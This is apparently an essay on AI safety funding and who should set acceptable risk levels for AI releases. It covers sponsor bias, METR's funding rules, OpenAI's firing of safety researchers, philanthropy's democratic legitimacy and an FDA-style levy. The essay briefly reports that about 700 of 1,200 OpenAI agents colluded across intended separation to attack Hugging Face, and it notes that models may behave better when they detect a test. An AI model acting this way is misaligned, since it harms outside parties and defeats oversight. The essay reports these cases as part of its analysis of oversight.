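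The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments about as carefully as the others did and were somewhat better at hiding who had received which treatment, so differences in these standard measures of quality can't explain the gap. A company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, or leave disappointing studies unpublished. It might also sponsor trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, in which case part of the gap isn't bias. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their own results, which is harder to explain without bias.

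This evidence applies most directly when an AI company pays for a test of its own model. Like a drug maker, the company can choose the comparison, set the conditions and decide whether to publish. The bias could be larger in AI, because drug makers must register many trials in advance and show their data to regulators, while no comparable register seems to exist for tests of AI models.

The medical result applies less well to a foundation that doesn't sell AI. Safety charities may also be tempted in the opposite direction to drug researchers. The charities' donors tend to believe that AI is dangerous, so an alarming result may attract more money than a reassuring one. The Cochrane review doesn't measure the size of that effect, and its 27 percent figure isn't a valid estimate for any kind of AI safety research.

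Studies of AI research have mostly counted ties to companies without testing whether the ties change results. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. Large technology companies had funded about half of the AI researchers whose funding the study could trace. The proportion rose to more than four-fifths when past jobs and internships at those companies were included.

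For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two major conferences. The share with a company-affiliated author rose from about a quarter in 2008–09 to more than half in 2018–19, and only 1 percent of all the papers discussed possible harms. Company money may have drawn researchers away from studying harm, but the study can't show this, because academics without company ties might have ignored the subject too.

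### Who paid for the Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how these influences can work in practice. Its link to Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research is looser than Stan claims under the heading "The grant that bought the investigation". Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. Only Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood, and METR's edition of the report describes Greenblatt as "contracting with METR". Coefficient's grant helped to sustain Redwood, but METR's donors may have paid for most of the investigation.

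Moskovitz and Tuna, Coefficient's main donors, had little financial reason to protect OpenAI. If their former stake in Anthropic had any influence, it would probably have favoured a harsh report on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Sceptics would have more reason to be suspicious if Redwood had investigated a breach at Anthropic.

In keeping with METR's policy, OpenAI paid no fee, but it gave the investigators free use of its models. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in their six days. They needed the models to search roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for three people to read. This support made them dependent on OpenAI's technology, although it didn't enrich them. They did much of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and they warn that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

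OpenAI had more influence through the terms of access than through money. It chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response.

The investigators had previously published a list of questions that this kind of investigation should answer, so it is possible to see what they gave up. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones on their list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test that the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. Three of the investigators' topics were left out:

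- whether the breach was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour

The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. OpenAI may have had practical reasons for these limits, because its own investigation was still under way and the first visit was meant to last only two days. But a company that wanted to protect its reputation would probably have excluded similar topics.

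Even so, the investigators published findings embarrassing to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The Jerusalem Post notes that nobody had previously reported the second number. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them far more data, including over a thousand further transcripts. Their analysis was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They also stated prominently that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

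There is no sign that Coefficient influenced the findings. OpenAI openly limited what the investigators could study, and they would have faced the same limits with a different funder.

### How close the money is to the developer

Money directly from a developer carries the greatest risk, because managers criticised in a report can refuse to fund another. Researchers on the company's own staff are even more exposed. One who left OpenAI accused it of silencing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied this and said it had expanded its economic research. A single dispute can't show how common the problem is.

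Donations from a developer's staff tie recipients to the company less directly. An employee can support a critical group without asking a manager, and many Anthropic employees joined because they worry about AI. But most of them also own shares, and Anthropic supplies three-quarters of some gifts through its staff matching scheme. Karnofsky has acknowledged that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for groups that might review it. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, and a group that relied on gifts from Anthropic employees might struggle to meet that standard.

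An outside foundation is even further removed from AI companies, although its donors may also own AI shares. Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR has received money on the fund's recommendation.

METR has one of the stricter published funding policies in the field. It has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Like the Hugging Face investigators, it accepts free use of AI companies' models.

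Refusing so much money makes hiring harder. METR's founder, Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the organisation has to compete with AI companies for staff. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, does accept some money from companies such as Google and from the British government, though most of its funding comes from grants and donations, according to *Support us*. Transformer found in March that three other safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on donations from developers' staff.

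METR's policy is a serious problem for the replacement claim. In the middle case, roughly $1 billion of the $1.9 billion a year for AI safety would come from Anthropic's fund, founders and staff, and the rest from the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a developer. A tester with METR's rules would have to refuse the Anthropic money if donors offered it directly, and would probably refuse the OpenAI Foundation's too. The testers with the strictest funding rules could therefore gain almost nothing, even if total funding for AI safety grew substantially.

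Funding free of conflicts of interest doesn't guarantee independence either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

That standard may be too strict for a field where so many qualified people know one another. METR could still avoid the closest relationships by choosing who works on each assessment. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time, and stricter funding rules wouldn't change that.

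### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside testers get much of their information from a developer's employees. During the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Pressure on a developer's employees can therefore weaken outside scrutiny even when the testers have no financial conflict of interest.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about the reason, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

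OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

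The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A company needs some control over confidential information, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while trying to help an outside investigator. But even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious if they don't know which conversation broke the rule.

Less than two weeks after the dismissals, METR still announced that a trial exercise had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In November OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and disputes. These rules could protect staff who speak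 to assessors or make staff more guarded, depending on how OpenAI applies them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but many safety researchers think the company's new programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but still welcomes the programme, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to let the evaluators in.

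### What donors and recipients can do about conflicts

Each of the usual remedies deals with only part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selling donated shares | The group's own loss when it publishes criticism | The donor's interest in any shares it keeps |
| Pooled funds | One donor's power to punish a group | The fund manager's power to choose groups |
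| Long unrestricted grants | Self-censorship, and control over questions | Pressure as renewal approaches |
| Disclosure | Hidden conflicts | The conflicts themselves |

Selling the shares is the simplest remedy. In the earlier example, the group would have lost nothing by publishing if it had moved its $50 million into government bonds. It would miss any later rise in the share price, but a testing group shouldn't want to profit from the success of a company it tests. Lock-ups will delay many sales until spring 2027, so a group that tests Anthropic could refuse stock and ask donors to wait until they have cash.

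A pooled fund combines money from several donors and lets a manager choose the grants. If 20 donors each contribute $5 million a year and one leaves because of a critical report, the fund loses 5 percent of its income. A group with a single donor could lose all its income. Pooling offers less protection if all 20 donors work at Anthropic, since the same report might upset them all.

Pooling donations might also allow some money from AI company staff to reach testers with strict funding rules. METR already accepts grants from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy. If an Anthropic employee gave to such a fund without naming a recipient, METR might not regard the grant as made at that employee's direction. This would be a real separation only if the fund's manager could ignore the donors' wishes, and otherwise a loophole. Pooling also gives more power to whoever runs the fund.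 Coefficient Giving, already the dominant donor, now runs funds that others can join, so it could choose an even larger share of the field's projects.

Long, unrestricted grants are the best way to reduce self-censorship. A group that receives $50 million over five years can publish an unwelcome report in the first year and still have four years to find another donor, while a group that must renew a $10 million grant every year has at most a year. If the grant is also unrestricted, the group can choose its own questions. The donor loses some control over quality, because it can't easily stop paying if the work is poor. Some pressure to self-censor will return in the final year unless the group has several grants that end at different times.

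Disclosing funding takes little effort, but it has to happen early enough to matter. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a difficult maths test, with funding from OpenAI. Under their agreement, Epoch AI couldn't disclose this support until about the time OpenAI announced strong results on the test in December 2024. Some mathematicians who wrote problems for the test hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the contributors.

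Even early disclosure only warns readers about a possible bias. Cochrane's reviewers could compare studies because they knew who had sponsored them, and the results still differed depending on the sponsor.

Testers also need to disclose their terms of access, and donors usually can't negotiate those terms for them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly describe the conditions and limits of their work. If OpenAI refused an important request, readers could at least learn that the evaluation was incomplete.

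Recipients' freedom to criticise also depends on who controls publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning. A delay with no fixed end would let the company choose when the public learned of a finding.

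Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted better terms for a METR report on whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies that build them. The four companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

### Governments have conflicts of interest too

Public funding would remove a tester's dependence on AI shares, but governments also want things from AI companies. Britain's government accepted model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. A government that relies on a model for military work may have good reasons to keep the model's weaknesses secret, but secrecy also makes it easier to hide a bad purchase.

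Government testers can censor themselves too. The UK AI Security Institute relies on developers agreeing to give it access to their models, so a developer could respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model, as it could with METR. Staff may also worry about upsetting ministers who are trying to persuade the same company to build a data centre in Britain.

Public and private testing are not fully separate either. The British institute helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for advice on the risk of losing control of AI. If METR's staff are too close to people at Anthropic, that could affect the advice regulators receive. A regulator that hired its own experts would probably recruit from the same small field.

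So a public tester isn't automatically more independent than a private one. The state's main advantage is that its bodies have different interests. The Jerusalem Post reported that after the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of American states that included Alabama wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency and accountability. OpenAI had not invited them and couldn't limit them to seven questions. A state attorney general may want publicity and know little about AI, but doesn't share the Defense Department's interest in buying OpenAI's models.

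The government's conflict of interest is worst when the same department both promotes the AI industry and tests its products. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology does both, since it runs the institute that does the testing. The institute's findings would be more credible if it could publish them without a minister's approval.

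## Deciding who may set the level of risk for the public

A private tester with no conflicts of interest, the best scientists and a policy of publishing everything it found would still have no right to decide how much danger other people should live with. No powerful AI model is perfectly safe, so somebody has to decide what probability of a mass-casualty accident is acceptable before a developer releases a model.

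Suppose experts agree that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people in the year after its release. They also expect the model to speed up medical research enough to save 100 lives that year. The expected number of deaths from an accident is one, so somebody who counts only expected lives would release the model. Somebody else might refuse, because a catastrophe does harm that a count of deaths leaves out, or because the people exposed to the risk aren't the ones who will get the medicine. Better science could correct the estimate of 1 in 10,000, but it couldn't show which of them is right.

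The limit matters more as developers release more models. If they released 100 such models over a decade, the chance of at least one accident would be about 1 percent. With a limit of 1 in a million for each model, the chance would be at most about 0.01 percent.

Public bodies already set limits like this for other dangers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, has proposed that a single site's risk of an accident killing 50 or more people be considered intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 addresses accidents of about that size but lets each developer decide how much risk to accept, so for now private people make this decision for everyone their models could harm.

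### Experiments that the public can reject

Reich's book *Just Giving* (2018) argues that a large foundation is an odd institution for a democracy. Voters can't remove its board, and it has no customers who could stop buying from it. It must file a tax form, but it doesn't have to explain its strategy or publish its evaluations.

Reich still defends foundations, arguing that their lack of accountability is an advantage in two ways. Politicians tend to fund what the majority wants, so donors can add variety by paying for things that only a minority values. Foundations can also run long, risky experiments because they don't answer to voters or customers. Reich thinks the second argument is stronger.

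Reich's defence of private experiments depends on the public later deciding whether to continue them. Andrew Carnegie paid for public libraries, and towns and states later chose to keep funding them. NCFP's *Philanthropy as Democracy Enhancement*, a guide for donors that Reich co-wrote, says that handing successful work to government ensures "some democratic buy-in". It describes private programmes as auditioning for a public role. A donor who relies on Reich's argument therefore can't also hold that the public never needs to decide.

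Much AI safety work fits this pattern well. Open Philanthropy paid for the Cybench test, and national institutes were free to adopt it or ignore it. The decision to release an AI model fits less well. A town that turned down a Carnegie library lost nothing it already had, but if a foundation approves a model with a 1 in 10,000 risk of an accident and the accident happens, the public finds out by being harmed. Voters could then demand a stricter limit for the next model, but that would be too late for the people this one killed. Reich's argument therefore supports donors who try out ways to measure the risk, but gives much less support to a donor who chooses how much risk other people should bear.

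### Control over other people's choices

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings starts from the assumptions that donors often mean well and that their gifts can save lives. In the Prindle Institute's *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), a podcast interview about the book, she describes two harms to democracy that can remain even if both assumptions are true.

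One objection to private funding is that it gives donors control over matters on which citizens should have an equal say. The Gates Foundation once offered money to American states applying for federal education grants if they could show that their plans matched its priorities for reform. Nobody was corrupt in the ordinary sense, since the officials presumably wanted more money for schools, but a rich donor could influence public policy in a way ordinary voters couldn't. A foundation could do the same in AI by offering a state's new AI office $50 million if it adopted the foundation's risk limit for AI releases.

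Her other concern is paternalism, which she defines as trying to influence people for their own good in a way that treats their judgement as inferior. A donor is paternalistic if they give a poor person a bag of toiletries because the person might waste cash. A foundation would be acting similarly if it set the release limit in private because it thought voters would panic at a figure like 1 in 10,000. Voters probably misjudge small probabilities, but so do many experts, and the foundation could try to explain the figure before deciding to withhold it.

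Saunders-Hastings asks who should control the particular decision. People should make the choices that concern their own lives and share control over choices that affect them in common. The release limit is a shared choice, because nobody can choose their own level of exposure to a pandemic that a model helped to start.

Theodore Lechterman, another political theorist, puts the principle more strongly. To be fully legitimate, he writes, "major social outcomes must issue from collectively authorized decisions". In *Critical Dialogue*, a published exchange between the two, Saunders-Hastings praises this account but asks how just and democratic a state must be before it can claim such decisions for itself. Her question is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants governments to set the level of risk.

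### Why doing the work well doesn't confer authority

In *The Privatized State* (2020), the political theorist Chiara Cordelli gives the most direct reason to think competence isn't enough. She builds on Immanuel Kant's idea that people who disagree in good faith about their rights need a common authority to settle the matter. If one person enforces a private judgement on the others, they are subject to that person's will, even if the judgement is wise. A legitimate public institution can decide in everyone's name, but a private body can't acquire that standing by making good decisions.

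Suppose a foundation sets a risk limit of 1 in a million, and a parliament sets the same limit after a year of debate. People who wanted a stricter limit lost the vote in parliament, but they can argue for it again at the next election. They had no vote on the foundation's limit, which its board could change next month without asking them.

Cordelli writes mainly about governments that hand public work to private contractors. A donor who sets a risk limit without being asked has an even weaker claim to do so than a contractor, who at least has the government's permission.

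The argument also applies to choices that look technical. Even if the law limited the risk to 1 in a million, somebody would have to decide which tests count and what to do about a model that behaves better when it detects a test. Those choices could change the real level of risk by a factor of a hundred. Cordelli accepts that officials need some discretion when they apply a law, but she argues that private contractors who exercise it are in effect making law on their own judgement.

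Vredenburgh argues in *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* that public officials have a version of this problem too, and concludes that bureaucracies need more democratic control. Officials proposed the Health and Safety Executive's 1 in 5,000 figure in guidance. Voters didn't choose it, and most people in Britain have probably never heard of it. The state's advantage is therefore smaller than Cordelli's contrast suggests, but ministers and Parliament can still overrule a regulator, while they have no similar power over a foundation's opinion.

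Cordelli resists judging private bodies only by whether they leave people better off. In a passage Maffettone quotes in *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy*, she warns that this would reduce government to "a provider of particular goods and services". A critic might answer that results should count for more, because most people would want a foundation's rule to prevail if it would prevent a million deaths and the public rule wouldn't. An emergency that severe might excuse somebody for acting without authority, but it wouldn't give the foundation a standing right to set limits in ordinary years, when nobody can yet tell whose rule is better.

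### The public's share of a tax-free gift

Donors sometimes answer their critics by saying that the money is theirs. Reich retells a story from Mark Dowie's *American Foundations* (2002) about the financier George Soros, who is said to have ended an argument over grants at one of his foundations with "This is my money. We will do it my way." A junior employee, who didn't stay in the job much longer, replied that without the foundation, "about half of it would be in the Treasury".

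For example, an early Anthropic employee might have $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes tax rates of 25 percent on capital gains and 40 percent on other income.

| | Sells the shares and keeps the money | Gives the shares to charity |
|---|---|---|
| Charity receives | nothing | $1,000,000 |
| Capital gains tax | $250,000 | nothing |
| Income tax saved through the deduction | nothing | $400,000 |
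| Employee ends up with | $750,000 | $400,000 |

The gift costs the employee $350,000, the difference between $750,000 and $400,000. The public forgoes the other $650,000 in tax, $250,000 on capital gains and $400,000 on income. On these assumptions, taxpayers fund almost two-thirds of a gift that the employee alone directs.

The public's share could be much lower. US law limits how much of a year's income a donor can deduct, so a founder whose shares are worth thousands of times a yearly salary may be able to use little of the deduction. If the founder couldn't use it at all, the public would forgo only the $250,000. If the founder also would never have sold the shares, the public might forgo almost nothing.

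The lost tax revenue could still be large compared with public spending on AI safety. Anthropic's staff have pledged shares worth about $21 billion at the price on 23 November. If those shares cost them almost nothing and they would otherwise have sold them all, the capital gains tax alone would come to more than $5 billion, or about ten years of government spending on AI safety at the highest estimate of $500 million a year. However, a treasury would be unlikely to spend the extra revenue on AI safety.

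The argument applies differently to the other large pools. The OpenAI Foundation got its stake through a corporate restructuring, not from a donor who claimed a deduction, so its main tax benefit is that it can sell shares without the usual tax on the gain. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund isn't a charity, and the company presumably gets no charitable deduction for moving shares into its own subsidiary.

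A tax subsidy gives the public a reason to demand openness about how donors spend the money. Saunders-Hastings suggests allowing the deduction only for gifts without conditions, which would reduce donors' control without sending all the money to the government. But the subsidy doesn't explain why donors have no right to set the release limit. Carnegie and Rockefeller began giving before the federal deduction existed, and a foundation built entirely from taxed income would have no better right to expose strangers to a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster.

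### Whether governments have a better claim

Defenders of private giving can point out that many donors represent a wider range of views than one ministry. Reich accepts that these will be rich people's views, but thinks that a "plutocratic tempering of government orthodoxy" may be better than none. This is a good argument about research, because if a ministry backs only one approach to making models safe and that approach fails, it helps if donors have paid for five others.

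Variety is much less useful for a limit that has to protect everyone. Suppose five foundations each set the limit for one developer, and each developer releases one model at its limit. Four of the foundations accept a risk of 1 in a million and the fifth accepts 1 in 1,000. More than 99 percent of the public's total risk would come from the fifth, so the caution of the other four would do little to protect the public. AI safety donors aren't very varied either, since Coefficient Giving dominates the field and many of the new donors will have made their fortunes at the same company. In a review of *Just Giving*, Robeyns suggests that thousands of citizens could pool small donations to pay for experiments. That would add variety without giving the rich more power, but it would be slower.

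A stronger reply is that elected governments neglect people who can't vote for them. A politician who faces an election in two years has little reason to protect people who will be born in 2080. Robeyns sees a role for wealthy donors here, because they can quickly fund movements that press governments to deal with an urgent crisis. On this view, donors would correct a failure of democracy while still working through governments.

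This gives donors a good reason to argue for a stricter limit than voters would choose unprompted. It doesn't support a looser one, because people born in 2080 have authorised neither a foundation nor a parliament to accept a risk for them. A developer that thinks the legal limit is too lax can withhold its own model, which may deprive people of a useful product but doesn't expose them to an accident. So it is reasonable for private bodies to need permission only when they want to take more risk than the public limit allows.

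Governments also can't easily claim to represent everyone at risk. Only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, but an accident with an American model could kill people anywhere. If Congress accepted a 1 in 10,000 risk, people in Nigeria would face that risk without a vote in the decision. This is very close to the private rule that Cordelli objects to. Saunders-Hastings is right that we can't assume public institutions represent everyone concerned.

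Handing the decision to donors wouldn't solve this, because the largest AI donors are mostly American too. Other countries and the European Union could set their own limits for models sold in their markets, and governments could agree on a common limit. Donors could help poorer countries hire experts for those negotiations. But Saunders-Hastings warns that foreign gifts can make public services answer to outsiders instead of to the country's own citizens. A foundation that paid for a country's whole AI institute might end up choosing that country's limit.

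Some governments have no good claim to represent even their own citizens, and a dictatorship's limit on risk isn't legitimate just because a ministry issued it. A private group that secretly helps people there avoid a dangerous model may be doing the right thing. Lechterman allows that private bodies may have to stand in when public institutions fail. He thinks they then take on democratic duties, such as giving the people affected a real chance to comment on and oversee what they do, and that the arrangement should stay "self-consciously temporary". This seems the best answer to Saunders-Hastings's question about flawed states, though it is easy to abuse, because a company that dislikes a rule could decide that the government behind it isn't democratic enough.

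*Money, Power, and Constraint*, a Boston Review reply to Reich's essay, argues that foundations also face more informal pressure than he suggests. It compares them with American federal judges, who don't face elections either but still tend to follow public opinion. A foundation may well drop an unpopular policy to protect its reputation. But elected politicians choose federal judges and can rewrite most of the laws those judges apply, while a foundation's board members usually choose their own successors.

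### Whom people trust to oversee AI

Americans want the government to do more about AI but doubt that it will do so well. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found in October that 66 percent wanted more regulation, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, while 12 percent wanted less. Earlier in the year, 65 percent of the 1,330 adults surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) thought the government had done too little. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten want the US government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

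But 67 percent have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). This distrust seems to depend partly on who is in office. Between a survey under President Biden and one under President Trump, the share of doubters rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. Replacing the president might not reduce the distrust much, since Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

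In surveys, Americans trust independent experts to govern AI more than they trust technology companies or the federal government. Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, found that 56 percent trusted such experts, compared with 50 percent for technology companies and 35 percent for the federal government. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports higher trust in another survey but the same order, with experts at 71 percent, companies at 61 percent and federal agencies at 51 percent. Navigator Research also found that people most trusted experts outside both government and industry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent support for independent safety standards.

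These results weaken the case for having a ministry run everything, and they lend some support to private funding, because donors can pay for independent experts. But people who trust experts to judge a model's safety may not want a foundation to choose and pay those experts, particularly if its money comes from AI shares. The answers also depend on the question. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The industry was the most common single choice, but 61 percent chose some part of government.

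People who distrust the government's competence may still think that only an elected body has the right to set the limit. The questions about trust don't separate estimating a risk from deciding how much of it is acceptable, and a respondent could want experts to do the first and Congress to do the second. All these surveys are also American, so they leave out the other 96 percent of people who might be exposed.

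### Which tasks need public authorisation

The case against private power can go too far. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) parodies Reich's *Just Giving* by applying its complaints to books. It calls *Just Giving* itself an "unaccountable, nontransparent, and perpetual exercise of power", because nobody voted for Reich to write it and it may influence policy for decades. The parody works because authors don't need permission to publish an argument. AI differs from publishing because a reader can put a book down or write a reply, while a person can't opt out of an accident caused by somebody else's model.

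A workable rule based on that difference is that a private body needs public authorisation when it sets limits others must obey or exposes people to a serious risk they can't refuse.

| Task | Needs public authorisation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research on safety methods | No | If it fails, the donor loses the money |
| Estimating the chance of an accident | No | Other experts can check the estimate |
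| Publishing findings or arguing for a limit | No | Readers can disagree |
| Keeping back one's own model | No | It exposes nobody to an accident |
| Setting the limit for all developers | Yes | It binds people who may reasonably disagree |
| Releasing a model that could cause mass casualties | Yes | The people exposed can't opt out |
| Research that could itself cause mass casualties | Yes | It imposes the same kind of risk as a release |

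Safety research can itself put the public at risk. A laboratory that trained a model to design new pathogens, in order to test safeguards against it, could cause the accident it was trying to prevent. Publishing findings can also endanger the public if they include working instructions for a weapon. Most safety research poses no comparable danger, and requiring every researcher to apply for permission would mainly protect AI companies from criticism.

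A legislature could authorise a level of risk without voting on every model. It could set the maximum risk, or tell a regulator how to set it, and leave individual cases to officials it can overrule. The regulator could use estimates from private testers, as long as it could reject them.

Until a legislature acts, developers will keep choosing their own risk limits, because releasing a system means accepting some level of risk. Lechterman's conditions for private bodies that stand in for a government are a reasonable minimum. A developer could publish the probability of disaster it is willing to accept, let outsiders challenge the number and the evidence, and commit in advance to accepting a stricter public limit.

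## Choosing how to put private money behind public authority

A legislature that limits the risk from AI models still needs somebody to check that developers obey. AI companies and their shareholders could pay for those checks without getting the final say. The main ways to arrange this differ in who controls the money after it is paid.

| Method | How the money moves | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
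| Compulsory fee | Companies pay a regulator every year because the law requires it | The legislature and the regulator, though companies may negotiate the terms |
| Gift or joint fund | Donors add money to a government programme | The agency, within any conditions the donors set |
| Tax or transfer of shares | Companies or their owners hand cash or shares to the state | The legislature, or a public fund it creates |
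| Political donation | Donors pay campaigners to press for new laws and budgets | The campaign group, within any conditions the donors set |

### Fees that the law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. A company pays one fee when it applies for approval of a new drug, and another every year for each approved drug. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* explains that the agency pools this money, so no company pays for the review of its own drug. About 80 percent of the money comes from the yearly fees, so rejecting one application costs the agency little.

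User fees covered 7 percent of the FDA's cost of reviewing drugs in 1993 and 75 percent in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*, 2024). In fiscal year 2026, they supplied $1.8 billion of the $2.5 billion budget for human drugs and about half of the FDA's total budget (Congressional Research Service, *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*, 2026).

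The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency doctors. Two of the 15 studies reviewed in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) disagree about how much the fees themselves contributed. Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that approval times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 extra staff, and concluded that it didn't matter who paid them. Olson found in 2004 that fees cut the average review time by 34 percent even after allowing for the extra resources. If Carpenter is right, Congress could have achieved nearly the same result with taxes.

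The main worry about fees is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. There is little evidence for this. Ten of the 15 studies mainly measured how fast the FDA approved drugs, and speed alone can't show whether it approved worse drugs. Carpenter's team found no sign that larger or more politically active companies gained more from the fees. However, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 against the advice of its own independent committee, and a congressional inquiry found that the agency had collaborated inappropriately with the manufacturer. That was a serious failure, but the case doesn't show that fees caused it.

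Industry's influence is easier to see when the fees come up for renewal. Every five years the FDA negotiates privately with drug companies and agrees to goals, such as deadlines for reviews, in return for the money. Congress has generally accepted these agreements unchanged. The law also requires parallel meetings with the public, but 45 of the 54 people checked from the latest completed round had ties to the drug industry, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026).

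Companies can also use these talks to change policy. In the current round, the government had wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug on people outside the United States. BioCentury (2026) reported in April that the industry seemed to have replaced the penalty with a $2 million discount for companies that do these tests in the United States. The FDA is in a weak position to refuse such requests. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the agency's authority to collect the fees ends in September 2027 unless Congress passes a new law.

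### What a levy on AI developers could raise

If the frontier developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a law requiring them to pay 0.1 percent of it to a regulator would raise $100 million a year, about ten times the last known budget of the American AI institute. OpenAI, with revenue of about $50 billion, would pay half. Each company's payment would equal just under nine hours of its revenue. A rate of 0.5 percent would raise $500 million a year, enough to match the highest estimate of what all governments now spend on AI safety.

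A levy on revenue is also steadier than a donation of shares. If AI share prices fell by a quarter while customers kept paying for the models, donors' holdings would shrink by a quarter but the levy would raise as much as before. The levy would still raise less if revenue fell, so the regulator would need a reserve. The FDA, for example, aims to keep enough fee money in reserve for 10 to 14 weeks of work.

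Charging a percentage of profit would be riskier. The EU makes large online platforms pay for their own supervision, but it caps the fee at 0.05 percent of worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. Under a similar cap, some AI developers might pay nothing for years because they spend so much on computing. The law should also set out how the fee is calculated. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the European Commission had put its method in the wrong kind of legal act, though the court gave it time to correct the mistake.

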